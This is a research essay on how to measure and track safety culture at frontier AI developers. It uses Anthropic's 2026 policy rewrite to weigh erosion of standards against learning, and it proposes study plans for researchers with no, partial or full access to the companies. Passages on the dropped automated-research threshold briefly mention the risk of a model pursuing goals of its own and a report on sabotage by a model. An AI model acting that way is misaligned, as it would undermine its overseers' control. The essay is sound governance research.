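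The share of a developer's staff who work on safety depends mainly on who counts as safety staff. A developer with 2,000 employees might have 40 alignment researchers, 30 people who test models for dangerous capabilities, 70 who deal with misuse by customers and 110 in security. Another 200 engineers might spend a fifth of their time on safeguards, which is equivalent to 40 full-time jobs. A strict observer would count only the alignment researchers, or 2 per cent of the staff, while the company could defend a count of 290, or 14.5 per cent. Both figures are accurate, so they can't settle a dispute between the company and a critic.

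Changes in the number of people who hold certain roles are easier to measure than the number itself, provided that the definition of those roles stays fixed. Career profiles on sites such as LinkedIn keep the dates of earlier jobs, so a researcher can reconstruct how many people held those roles in 2022 even if nobody counted them then. But if a developer moves its 30 testers into product groups and calls them engineers, a count by title will miss all of them, even if their work hasn't changed. The researcher should follow the 30 individuals and ask what they do now. Some people also delete their profiles or never create one, and those in sensitive security work may be the most likely to do so.

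The total can also mislead when a company grows. If the number of alignment researchers rises from 40 to 60 while the staff doubles, their share of the staff falls by a quarter. A study should record both the number and the share, because the number affects how much research gets done and the share affects who wins arguments.

Headcounts are becoming less informative as AI agents take over research. A team of ten with a large allocation of computing power may now run more safety tests than a team of 50 could in 2024. The team's share of computing power would be a better measure of priority, so the *New Yorker*'s figure for the superalignment team is valuable, and it is unfortunate that Anthropic withdrew the same comparison from METR's assessment. A researcher without that figure can still ask former members of a safety team how long they had to wait for machines compared with the people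 building the next product, since they are likely to remember.

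## Telling erosion from learning

A developer that loosens a safety rule may be letting its standards slip, or it may have found that the rule did little good. In October 2024, Anthropic doubled the maximum interval between full rounds of model tests from three months to six. It had recently missed the three-month deadline by three days, according to its policy log (Anthropic, 2026). The company said the short interval had led teams to test often rather than well. A critic could reply that Anthropic broke a rule and then relaxed it. Both accounts fit the facts, and we can't tell from counts like Zhu's which is right, because they record which way a commitment moved but not why.

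### The case for erosion

Barkett and colleagues argued in September 2026 that AI developers are structurally prone to drift towards failure. They identified four conditions that preceded the Challenger launch, the Three Mile Island accident and the 737 MAX crashes, and found all four at today's developers. In their account, the normalization of deviance that Vaughan described at NASA can happen even at a company that completes all its safety processes.

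One condition is production pressure. A handful of companies compete to release the best model, and governments treat AI as a matter of national security, so a test that might delay a launch looks like an obstacle. Barkett and colleagues conclude that people who argue for caution now have to prove their case, as Thiokol's engineers did. Their evidence that this happens in launch meetings is thin, since three of the four works they cite date from 2014, 2016 and 2018, before any of today's models existed. Competition can also favour caution. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, writes that he asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and that those companies then take more interest in it. He has a stake in this account, but a researcher could check it by asking the recruits.

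False assurance means treating a launch as proven safe because it caused no disaster. Barkett and colleagues call this inference logically invalid, which is a little too strong. If every launch had a 10 per cent chance of causing a serious accident, a run of 30 without one would happen only about 4 per cent of the time, so such a run is evidence against a risk that high. But it is only weak evidence against a 1 per cent risk, because the same run would then happen 74 per cent of the time. Past launches are also weak evidence about a new model that can do things its predecessors couldn't. A better objection is that developers have sometimes tightened their rules without a disaster. In May 2025, Anthropic activated stricter safeguards against chemical and biological misuse, although it was not sure that its models had become dangerous enough to need them.

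Barkett and colleagues cite the public departures of safety researchers as evidence of structural secrecy, which keeps warnings from the people who decide. But Jan Leike complained that OpenAI's leaders put other things ahead of safety, not that they were unaware of his team's needs. Better reporting lines would solve the problem of executives never hearing a warning, but not that of executives who hear it and launch anyway.

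The last condition is weak outside oversight. AI developers write their own safety rules, run the tests and judge the results, much as Boeing's employees certified parts of Boeing's aircraft. However, the American aviation regulator had decades to grow close to Boeing, while AI developers started with almost no outside oversight and now have more of it. So it is fair to call this oversight weak, but harder to argue that it is eroding. Barkett and colleagues partly answer this objection by arguing that expertise accumulates where people build the models, so outsiders may fall further behind even as their formal powers grow.

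The four conditions make erosion plausible but don't show that it has happened. Barkett and colleagues also cite a review of 33 studies that found normalization of deviance in every industry it covered, from oil to healthcare. But the reviewers collected studies that applied the concept, and researchers who apply a concept usually find examples of it.

Barkett and colleagues concede that the departures of safety researchers, the revisions of safety frameworks and the gap between benchmark scores and real safety are "also consistent with organizations learning and adapting under difficult conditions". They think the full evidence for normalization exists only after a disaster. Although they say people in AI are much more aware of the danger than people at NASA or Boeing were, they doubt that awareness is enough.

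### A test based on timing

Barkett and colleagues propose a partial way to tell erosion from learning. Revisions should follow new safety evidence, such as a surprising test result or an incident, if a company is learning, and competitive events, such as a rival's launch, if its standards are eroding. They also expect erosion to make the language more permissive and further entrench clauses about competitors, and learning to lead companies to qualify or strengthen their capability thresholds. "Qualify" is a poor word here, because qualifying a threshold often weakens it.

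Rivals release models so often that a revision published soon after a release is weak evidence that the release prompted it. If rivals made 20 notable releases a year at random times, a revision published on a random day would have an 81 per cent chance of falling within 30 days after one. A researcher therefore has to compare the revision dates with randomly chosen dates, and needs many revisions to see a difference.

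A rival's release can provide evidence about safety. If a competitor sells a model with an ability that everyone considered dangerous, and a year of careful monitoring finds no misuse, other developers have some reason to relax their rules about that ability. The same launch also gives them a commercial reason to do so.

Companies can also choose their reasons after the decision. Every rule has flaws, and a team that wants to launch sooner can usually find a test result that exposes one. A published explanation is therefore weak evidence unless the same argument appears in documents written before the decision.

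A company may loosen one rule and add a better one in the same revision. A single verdict on the whole document would hide this, so a researcher should apply the test to each commitment separately.

### Anthropic's rewrite of February 2026

All of these difficulties arise with version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which replaced version 2.2 on 24 February 2026. Under the old policy, Anthropic would not train or deploy a model that could cause a catastrophe unless it had safeguards to keep the risk acceptable. This implied that it would pause if the safeguards weren't ready. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund for the research group GovAI, explains that the company dropped this commitment but kept the safeguards it already had. Anthropic had also planned to protect more capable models from theft by state-backed hackers, but the new policy makes this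 a recommendation to the whole industry instead.

Anthropic also now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months on its public models and any internal ones that pose significant extra risk. It has added a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which sets out public but nonbinding goals.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2025 | Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, begins to push for it, by his own account |
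| May 2025 | Version 2.2 stops requiring protection against theft by sophisticated insiders; Anthropic activates the security standard in question the same month |
| 5 February 2026 | Anthropic releases Claude Opus 4.6, and OpenAI releases GPT-5.3-Codex |
| 10 February 2026 | Anthropic reports growing difficulty in ruling out that its models can do an entry-level researcher's job |
| 19 February 2026 | Google releases Gemini 3.1 Pro |
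| 24 February 2026 | Version 3.0 takes effect |

The revision's publication date is consistent with both learning and erosion, because it came two weeks after new safety evidence and less than three weeks after a rival's launch. But work on the revision had begun a year earlier, so no event in February 2026 can have started it. Google's launch is an especially poor candidate, because Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) dates one of the new roadmap goals to the same day.

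Starting from February 2025 doesn't settle the question either. In January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, and President Trump revoked an executive order on AI safety. A researcher would need to know whether either event came up when Karnofsky first made his case.

In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons for the rewrite. First, its capability thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests didn't show that the risk was high. A longer laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are out by the time they end. Second, governments had moved slowly and the political climate had turned against regulation. Third, one company probably could not meet the highest requirements alone. Anthropic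 cited a RAND report that described the strictest level of security as "currently not possible".

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) itself puts more weight on rivals. It says that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace. Anthropic added that this had not yet happened but looked likely enough to prepare for. Williams and Freund mention another reason, that the old policy gave the company an incentive not to admit a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced a pause.

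Anthropic cites both safety evidence and competition in its explanation. The ambiguous biology results support interpreting the change as learning. If it were erosion, Barkett and colleagues would expect both the concern about rivals and the changes to the clause about competitors. In the first version, Anthropic could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency". In the second, it could do so if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards. In version 3.0, most of the stronger measures depend on what others do. However, some new clauses make Anthropic more careful. For example, if it has clear evidence that it is well ahead with a highly capable model, it must delay until it can make a strong case that the risk of catastrophe is contained.

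The most suspicious change is the removal of a threshold. Under version 2.2, once a model could fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher, Anthropic had to make an affirmative case that it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing goals of its own. On 10 February, the company judged that Opus 4.6 had not reached this point, but said that ruling it out required more subjective judgement than it liked. Two weeks later, it removed both the threshold and the requirement. This could be erosion, if Anthropic was dropping a rule just before it would have applied, or learning, if it was dropping a threshold that nobody could measure. Anthropic had voluntarily published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6, which somewhat supports the second reading because the report contained much of the case that the rule would have required.

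Critics concentrated on the broken promise. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, credited the company with admitting the change in advance, but argued that people had relied on the earlier commitments. He quoted Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, as saying that Anthropic employees had told him more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. But Habryka called the old policy unworkable and thought Anthropic was right to abandon it. A company can break a promise because it has learned something, so a broken promise can damage trust without showing that the company's safety culture has eroded.

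thezvi also suspected that Anthropic had mostly been deciding by its own sense of what was reasonable when it released Opus 4.6. If so, the practice had changed before the text, and a study that dates the change to 24 February would look for its causes in the wrong months.

Later events offer some evidence on whether the new measures were real replacements. In April, version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose its directors, the power to approve outside reviewers of Risk Reports. In October, Anthropic completed a roadmap goal almost three months early by building an automated system to find ways around its safeguards against biological weapons. This is evidence of learning, though Anthropic sets these goals and grades its own progress. The thresholds also keep changing. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August lists new versions of the thresholds for automated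 research and for novel biological and chemical weapons, so a researcher can't simply compare its conclusions with February's.

### Hoops and smoking guns

Political scientists use a method called process tracing to choose between explanations of a single case. The researcher works out what each explanation implies about the steps between cause and outcome, then looks for evidence of those steps. Collier's *Understanding Process Tracing* describes four tests, two of which are especially useful here.

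A hoop test checks for something that must be there if the explanation is true. According to BetterEvaluation, a website on evaluation methods, failing a hoop test rules an explanation out, while passing keeps it possible but doesn't prove it. A smoking-gun test looks for evidence that would be very hard to explain any other way. Finding it strongly supports the explanation, but not finding it weakens the explanation only a little, because such evidence is usually missing even when the explanation is true.

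For Anthropic's rewrite, the explanation that competition eroded safety culture passes its hoop test only if somebody raised rivals or launch dates before the company decided. The published policy suggests that somebody did, though a text written after the decision can't prove it. The learning explanation passes only if staff knew about the old rule's defects before anyone proposed replacing it. Anthropic activated its stricter biological safeguards in May 2025, and much of its struggle to interpret the biology results came later, but Karnofsky had begun pushing for the rewrite in February. The later results may have persuaded other people, but they can't have prompted his first proposal. Learning would still pass if he had seen earlier evidence of the same defect.

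Conclusive evidence of erosion would be a message from January 2026 saying that the next model would cross the research threshold in spring and that the rule had to be removed before then. For learning, it might be a memo from early 2025, when no model was near the threshold, showing that staff were spending months on measures that did little to reduce risk and proposing better ones.

To look for such evidence, a researcher would need dated drafts with their comments, the board's minutes, internal forecasts of when models would cross each threshold, and interviews with people who opposed the change. The drafts would be most useful for explaining why the research threshold was removed. If it was already missing from a draft of summer 2025, the difficulties with Opus 4.6 had nothing to do with its removal, but if it disappeared between 10 and 24 February, they probably contributed to it. The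 researcher would also need records of launches after the rewrite, to see whether a bad finding in a Risk Report ever delayed one.

An appendix to Bennett and Checkel's *Process Tracing* treats these tests in terms of probability. The figures in the next table are invented. Each ratio is the probability of the result under erosion divided by its probability under learning.

| Evidence | Chance of finding it under erosion | Chance under learning | Ratio if found | Ratio if not found |
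|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoop: rivals came up before the decision | 95% | 60% | 1.6 | 0.125 |
| Smoking gun: a message about removing the rule before it applied | 20% | 1% | 20 | 0.81 |

If a thorough search found no mention of rivals, the odds of learning over erosion would rise eightfold. Finding a mention would change the odds little, since people who were learning would probably have discussed rivals too. These figures assume full access to the messages. If Anthropic chose which ones to show, finding no mention of rivals would be almost no evidence of learning.

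### Working through an update

Bayes' rule combines such ratios into an overall judgement. Let E stand for erosion, L for learning, and A and B for two pieces of evidence:

odds of E after the evidence = odds of E before × P(A | E) / P(A | L) × P(B | A, E) / P(B | A, L)

P(A | E) is the probability of seeing A if erosion is the true explanation. The last fraction measures how likely B is once A is known.

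The evidence in this example is real, but the probabilities are invented. A researcher starts with even odds between erosion and learning. The first piece of evidence is that Anthropic removed the research threshold two weeks after saying it had become hard to rule out. The researcher gives this a 60 per cent chance under erosion and 30 per cent under learning, a ratio of 2. The second is that the new policy makes the stronger measures depend on rivals. The researcher gives this a 70 per cent chance under erosion and 50 per cent under learning, a ratio of 1.4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, the odds become 1 × 2 × 1.4 = 2.8 to 1 in favour of erosion, a probability of 2.8 / 3.8, or about 74 per cent.

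But A and B aren't independent. The same people wrote both changes into the same document, and anyone who had decided that Anthropic shouldn't carry heavy duties alone would probably have made both. Suppose that, given A, the chance of B is 88 per cent under erosion and 80 per cent under learning. B's likelihood ratio then drops from 1.4 to 1.1, which makes the odds of erosion 2.2 to 1 and its probability about 69 per cent. If A made B certain under both explanations, B would add no evidence, and the probability of erosion would be 67 per cent.

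The error from treating related reports as independent grows with the number of reports. If five independent news stories each seem 1.4 times as likely under erosion as under learning, together they raise the probability of erosion from 50 to 84 per cent. If all five rely on the same unhappy employee, they count as one story and raise it to only 58 per cent.

The result also depends on the starting odds. A reader who began by thinking learning three times as likely as erosion would end with a 48 per cent probability of erosion, even with the full ratio of 2.8. Researchers should therefore publish the ratio for each piece of evidence, so that readers can apply the ratios to their own starting odds. They should also include evidence for learning. If the early completion of the roadmap goal is 1.5 times as likely under learning as under erosion, the probability of erosion drops from 69 to 59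 per cent.

The calculation also treats erosion and learning as the only possible explanations, and as mutually exclusive. In *2019 Addendum To accompany David Collier’s 2011 Process Tracing Article*, Collier (2019) credits the political scientist Sherry Zaks with showing that rival explanations can be true together. That is quite likely here. Anthropic may have learned that its thresholds were hard to measure and, because of competition, have chosen the least burdensome fix. A researcher could add "both" as a third explanation, or calculate the odds separately for the lost threshold, the dropped pause and the new Risk Reports.

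### Writing predictions down first

Every ratio in the example is open to bias because someone chose it after reading version 3.0. A researcher who already believes in erosion will find it natural for an eroding company to write such a document and will assign the numbers accordingly. Researchers can guard against this by writing down the probabilities before the next revision comes out.

Anthropic plans to publish a policy framework on the pace of AI development by 15 January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Plans AI Development Pace Framework by Jan. 15, 2027* (2026). Before then, a researcher could estimate how likely the framework is to contain a limit that binds Anthropic even if no rival accepts one. Suppose the researcher puts the chance at 60 per cent if the company is learning and 25 per cent if its standards are eroding. If the limit appears, the odds of learning over erosion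 rise by a factor of 2.4. If it doesn't, the odds of erosion over learning rise by a factor of almost 1.9. Recording these estimates in advance keeps the researcher from dismissing the limit as public relations if it appears and treating its absence as proof of decline if it doesn't.

It would help if two people who disagree wrote the predictions together and left a dated copy with someone else. They should leave out anything that both explanations predict equally well, such as a paragraph on the importance of safety. A prediction from April 2026 shows why they should also define their terms. thezvi expected Anthropic to keep releasing models almost regardless of risk, and promised to admit his mistake publicly if it ever paused for "an extended period, in a way that is importantly costly".

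On 30 November, Anthropic announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). Nine months earlier, it had dropped its commitment to pause. The announcement is evidence against the simplest account of erosion, in which a company that drops such a commitment no longer intends to hold anything back. But the pause covers releases, not development, and Amodei wrote the same month that pausing development was neither feasible nor desirable.

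Nobody can yet tell whether the pause fulfills the April prediction, because the prediction doesn't specify how long "extended" is or how much cost is enough. If the prediction had required six months without a new general release while a rival sold a more capable model, anyone could check it at the end of May 2027.

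## Three study plans for three levels of access

The three plans below are for tracking safety culture at leading AI developers from January 2027 to December 2031, with no access, partial access or full access to the companies. All three concern the same norm: when a safety test gives an ambiguous result shortly before a launch, does someone have to show that the model is safe, or that it is dangerous? The numbers in the plans are starting points, and a pilot study would probably change some of them.

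### Registering predictions first

Preregistration means depositing a dated study plan in an archive before collecting data. It is less common in interview and field research, where researchers often find their best questions halfway through a study. Researchers who favour the practice admit in the Center for Open Science's *Qualitative preregistration* that a narrow version could look like a "straight jacket".

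Haven, Errington and colleagues consulted 48 qualitative researchers for *Preregistering Qualitative Research* and arrived at 13 items for a preregistration form. They had invited 295 people, so those who took part may have favored preregistration more than most. Haven and colleagues think a time stamp shows readers that the researcher made a prediction before seeing the evidence. A time-stamped prediction also helps in exploratory work, because readers can see which findings match what the researcher already believed. Researchers can still change their plans, and Keele University's *Pre-registration* advises them to separate the planned parts of a design from those that may develop, and to log every change.

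For the launch norm, the researchers would plan how to define an ambiguous result, how to code launches and which thresholds count as change. If they publish the thresholds, a company could see that they are counting postponed launches and postpone an unimportant one. The researchers can instead deposit the thresholds under embargo. On the data-sharing site Figshare, for example, embargoed files typically stay private, but anyone can see that they exist (Figshare's *Embargoes and restricted access publishing*).

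### No access: documents, dates and people who have left

Two researchers could study Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, OpenAI and xAI from outside the companies. They could find out whether the companies' published duties have changed and whether people who left in different years describe launch decisions differently.

Every week, the researchers save dated copies of each company's safety framework, system cards and policy pages. They also keep a timeline of launches, known postponements, incidents and rivals' releases. When a system card gives the dates, they record how many days the company spent on safety tests before the launch.

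Each March and September, the researchers interview six people from each of five companies who left in the previous six months, for a total of 300 interviews over five years. They draw the names from a list of everyone they can find who left, so that public critics don't dominate. Interviewees describe the last launch they worked on, then judge three earlier launches at their company. The researchers choose these three launches in January 2027 and use the same ones throughout the study.

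Those earlier launches can't change, so if judgments of them change over time, something about the judges has changed. Suppose most people who leave in 2027 call a 2025 launch with two unfinished tests "normal", while most who leave in 2030 call it "reckless". Standards may have risen, or later news may have made the launch look worse. Including some launches that nobody wrote about afterwards would help separate the two explanations.

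There will be fewer witnesses to interview each year. If 100 people worked on a launch and a fifth of those remaining leave each year, 20 will leave in the first year and about eight in the fifth. Interviewees who weren't there can read and judge a one-page account of the launch instead, but the researchers should analyse their answers separately.

The researchers would report a change at a company if two things happened:

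- At least eight of a year's 12 leavers said that doubters had to prove danger, two years running, after a year in which at least eight had said the opposite. A shift towards caution would need the same numbers in reverse.
- The time spent on tests moved in the same direction.

If leavers' experiences were evenly split, there would be about a 19 per cent chance that at least eight of 12 gave a particular answer in any one year, and about a 4 per cent chance that this happened two years running. Across five companies, at least one false alarm is still fairly likely, so the test dates have to agree.

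They would report no change if at least eight of 12 gave the same answer in four of the five years, no year showed the opposite result, and test times stayed within their 2025–2026 range. This would hold even if the company had deleted clauses from its framework. Any other pattern would be inconclusive.

If this plan fails, the most likely reason is that former employees stop talking. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI accused of pressuring AI regulation advocates with subpoenas*, OpenAI demanded that Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode, hand over his communications with former OpenAI employees about California's Senate Bill 53. The Midas Project, which logs edits to AI companies' policies, received a nearly identical demand. At least seven nonprofits that had criticized OpenAI received subpoenas, according to NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits*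 (2025). OpenAI said the subpoenas were part of its legal dispute with Elon Musk and were meant to uncover conflicts of interest or ties to competitors. Even if that was the only reason, a former employee who has read about the subpoenas may decline an interview. If fewer than four people from a company accept in two consecutive rounds, the researchers should stop drawing conclusions from that company's interviews and rely on the documents.

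### Partial access: a staff panel run by a trustee

A yearly panel can show whether a company's safety culture is changing because staff are changing their minds or because different people work there. The best candidates are Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, because they have already accepted the same outside evaluator in METR's pilot. As trustee, a university survey centre would run the survey every October from 2027 to 2031, keep the individual answers, and give the companies the results on the day it publishes them.

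Staff would say how many planned tests their team had finished at the last launch, and who had to justify their position when a result was unclear. Every year, they would also judge the same short fictional case about an ambiguous test. Each person would make up a private code to link their answers, so the trustee would have no list of names to lose or hand over. People who joined before 2026 would form one cohort, and each later year's recruits would form another. Anyone who left would get the same questions when they did.

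The trustee would release results only for groups with more than 25 replies, as Norway's offshore survey does for individual facilities. Readers could still work out a smaller group's results by subtracting one table from another. Suppose 84 of a company's 120 respondents support waiting for the tests, and a second table shows that 79 of the 100 respondents outside the testing team do. Subtracting shows that only five of the 20 testers support waiting. The trustee therefore has to check each new table against everything it has already released.

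To count as a change of mind, a shift in support among the same people at one company would have to be at least ten points and last until the next wave, and their judgement of the story would have to shift with it. If the company average moved but these people's answers didn't, hiring would be the more likely cause. The trustee would then follow the new cohorts for two years to see whether their answers moved towards those of longer-serving staff.

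To report no change, the trustee should be able to rule out a shift of more than five percentage points in either direction, not merely fail to find a difference. If 14 per cent of respondents switch answers between waves, this takes about 215 people who answer both times. A small developer may not have that many willing staff.

The most likely failure is that discontented staff drop out until the panel represents only contented staff. The trustee can check for this by comparing the last answers of people who dropped out with those of people who stayed. If support for waiting had been 15 points higher among the dropouts, a stable average among the rest would be misleading.

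Engineers also have to think the survey is worth their time. *Studying People to Study AI* (Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 93 researchers in AI safety and ethics and found that those in technical fields tended to value research on people less. The study was about research into AI's effects on people, but engineers may feel the same about a culture survey. Questions with countable answers might persuade some of them that it is worthwhile.

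### Full access: a resident ethnographer and an outside reader

At one company, an ethnographer could watch what people do when an unclear test result conflicts with a launch date, and whether this changes over time. The ethnographer would spend the first eight months of 2027 learning how the tests work. They would then follow the first launch proposed after 1 March and after 1 September each year, from the first planning meeting until three months after release. The fixed dates would keep the company from offering only its most orderly launches. If the last one starts in March 2031, the study would cover eight launches and leave time for analysis.

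The data would include notes on meetings, dated test plans, messages about delays, and every version of the instructions for AI agents involved in the release. Before each round of tests, the team would write down which results it would find worrying. The ethnographer would also interview people who had lost arguments, since they are the most likely to remember the alternatives.

Outside auditors may soon need similar access. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes that auditors see governance records, interview staff, and combine periodic checks of safety culture with reviews after major releases or serious incidents. It also proposes letting companies correct factual errors without influencing the conclusions, and requiring cooling-off periods for people who move between audit and industry jobs. An ethnographer's contract could include both terms, along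 with an agreed right to publish.

The second researcher would work outside the company. After each launch, they would receive the field notes with names removed and write an interpretation before reading the ethnographer's. Suppose three engineers say nothing when a manager proposes to go ahead. The ethnographer, who knows them, may take this as agreement, while the second researcher may suspect fear. The two researchers can then look for evidence that would settle the question, such as whether the engineers raised doubts in private the day before. If they still disagree, they should publish both interpretations.

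An outside reader can't notice what the ethnographer has stopped writing down, so the second researcher should also interview former employees about the same launches.

The two would report a change if a different side had to make its case in three consecutive launches, at least one of them soon after a rival's release, and new staff followed the new practice without being told. They would report no change if the same side had to make its case in all eight launches, at least two of them soon after a rival's release. A new approval form would not affect either result.

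The most likely failure is that the company ends the study, perhaps because a new chief executive never agreed to it. Another risk is that the ethnographer stays but comes to see launches as the staff do, though the outside reader has some chance of noticing this.

### What a court can demand

In 1997, two professors, Michael Cusumano and David Yoffie, interviewed more than 40 current and former employees of the browser company Netscape for a book. Microsoft, which was defending an antitrust case, demanded their notes, tapes and transcripts. The First Circuit, the federal appeals court in Boston, protected the material in *In Re* (1998). The judges weighed Microsoft's need against the harm to research. It mattered to them that the professors had no part in the lawsuit and that Microsoft could question the Netscape employees itself.

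That last argument is weaker for a study with anonymous sources. The book named the people it quoted, so Microsoft knew whom to question. A company or plaintiff who can't tell which engineer spoke might persuade a judge that the information is available only from the notes.

The same court gave much less protection to Boston College's interviews with former paramilitaries, which British authorities wanted for a murder investigation. According to the First Circuit's *In re* (2013), breaking a promise of confidentiality in response to a criminal subpoena is not by itself a legally recognized injury. A lower court had ordered the release of 85 interviews, and the appeals court reduced that number to 11, the Reporters Committee for Freedom of the Press reported. Researchers can also be ordered to testify. In 1993, a federal judge jailed the doctoral student Rik Scarce for five months for refusing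 to tell a grand jury about his interviews with an animal rights activist (American Journalism Review's *The Press & the Law*).

Private lawsuits against AI developers are civil cases, so the Microsoft ruling is the closer precedent for them, though it doesn't bind courts in California. Governments are also demanding documents. In August 2026, the Alabama Attorney General (2026) demanded documents from OpenAI over a security incident, in a subpoena that defined the company as including its employees, officers and agents. A resident ethnographer with a company badge and laptop might have to argue about whether that definition covered them.

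Personal notes are not safe inside a company either. In March 2026, a federal magistrate judge granted a request by plaintiffs suing OpenAI for the journal of its president, Greg Brockman, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Magistrate Judge Wang just issued an important ruling on discovery disputes* (2026). The ethnographer should therefore work for a university, keep field notes on the university's computers, and have a contract stating that they are not the company's agent. METR's staff used Anthropic's equipment, which makes sense for handling technical secrets, but field notes stored there could become part of the company's records. The company could check notes for technical secrets before they leave the building, but it must never see who said what, so the ethnographer has to leave names out from the start.

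American researchers can sometimes obtain a Certificate of Confidentiality, which prohibits them from disclosing identifiable information even under subpoena. But the National Institutes of Health (NIH) page *Certificates of Confidentiality Frequently Asked Questions (FAQs)* says these certificates are only for health-related research, and BYU IRB's *Certificates of Confidentiality (CoC)* explains that studies without federal funding must fall within NIH's mission. A study of stress among AI engineers might qualify, but a study of launch decisions probably wouldn't. Laws that protect reporters' sources generally don't cover academics.

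After an earlier ruling in the Boston case, lawyers for the University of California advised researchers to consider not keeping names, and to promise confidentiality only "to the extent permitted by law" (University of California's *Recent federal case creates uncertainty for university researchers*). Drake and Maundrell contrast this kind of promise with the "ethics-first" approach of the criminologists Ted Palys and John Lowman, in which a researcher is prepared to defy a court. But Palys and Lowman concede in *When the police call, researchers require backup* (2014) that most researchers can do this only with their university's support. Before the first interview, researchers should get a written answer from the university on whether it will pay for lawyers and appeal an unfavourable ruling.

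### Sealed data and changes of staff

Boston College had sealed its interviews, but that couldn't protect them from a court. *Archives Beyond the Pale* (George 2013) recounts that the college initially chose not to appeal when a judge ordered the release, and that the courts refused to let two of the project's researchers join the case. Control over the data had passed to the institution that held it. The Heights, the college's student newspaper, reported that the college also couldn't find the coded key identifying three of the interviewees whose tapes were still in dispute.

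A five-year study needs several sealed deposits because its materials become safe to release at different times. Researchers could release the registered thresholds and the coded list of launches at the end of 2031, but hold back the field notes until 2036 and then admit only approved readers. The Qualitative Data Repository's *Data Access Policy* allows this kind of control over sensitive material. But ICPSR's *Can I delay the dissemination of my data?* limits the delay to three years from deposit, so notes deposited there in 2027 would become available in 2030, while the ethnographer was still at the company.

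If researchers have to keep a list of names, two people should know where it is, and the researchers should set a written schedule for destroying it. They must suspend the schedule if a subpoena arrives, because destroying evidence at that point could be a crime.

If the ethnographer leaves, their successor should overlap with them for one complete launch, and both should code that launch separately. Otherwise, a difference between the two observers could look like a change in the company. The trustee of the staff panel should also keep the same questions and coding rules when its own staff change.

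The contract with the company should bind future managers and any buyer, and require six months' notice to end the study. Six months would usually let the ethnographer see one more launch and interview people about the new management. A change of chief executive is one of the best opportunities to learn which habits depended on the previous one, so losing access then would be especially damaging to the study.

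### How the plans compare

The figures below are rough estimates of working time and exclude legal fees. The full-access figure includes five years each for the ethnographer and the outside reader, plus half-time help with data and contracts.

| Plan | Level of culture reached | Cost | Risk to informants | Independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No access | Artifacts and espoused values; assumptions only through memories | 10 person-years | Moderate: they no longer work there, but may fear lawsuits | High: no company can end the study |
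| Partial access | Safety climate; hints of assumptions from the story and the cohorts | 15 person-years | Low, if the trustee keeps no names and checks its tables | Medium: companies can leave, but can't edit results |
| Full access | All three levels, at one company | 12.5 person-years | High: colleagues may recognize a speaker from the scene | Lowest: the company controls entry, though not the conclusions |

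A funder who can afford only one plan should begin with the one that requires no access. It needs nobody's permission, and documents that companies replace in 2027 may be impossible to recover later. It would also provide a baseline before Illinois's first audits in 2028.

The other two plans become more useful once that record exists. Suppose people who leave a company describe falling standards, while answers from its staff panel stay the same. The leavers may be unusual, or the remaining staff may have lowered their idea of what counts as careful. An ethnographer who had watched several launches there could check which explanation fits, starting with the most recent request for more time.
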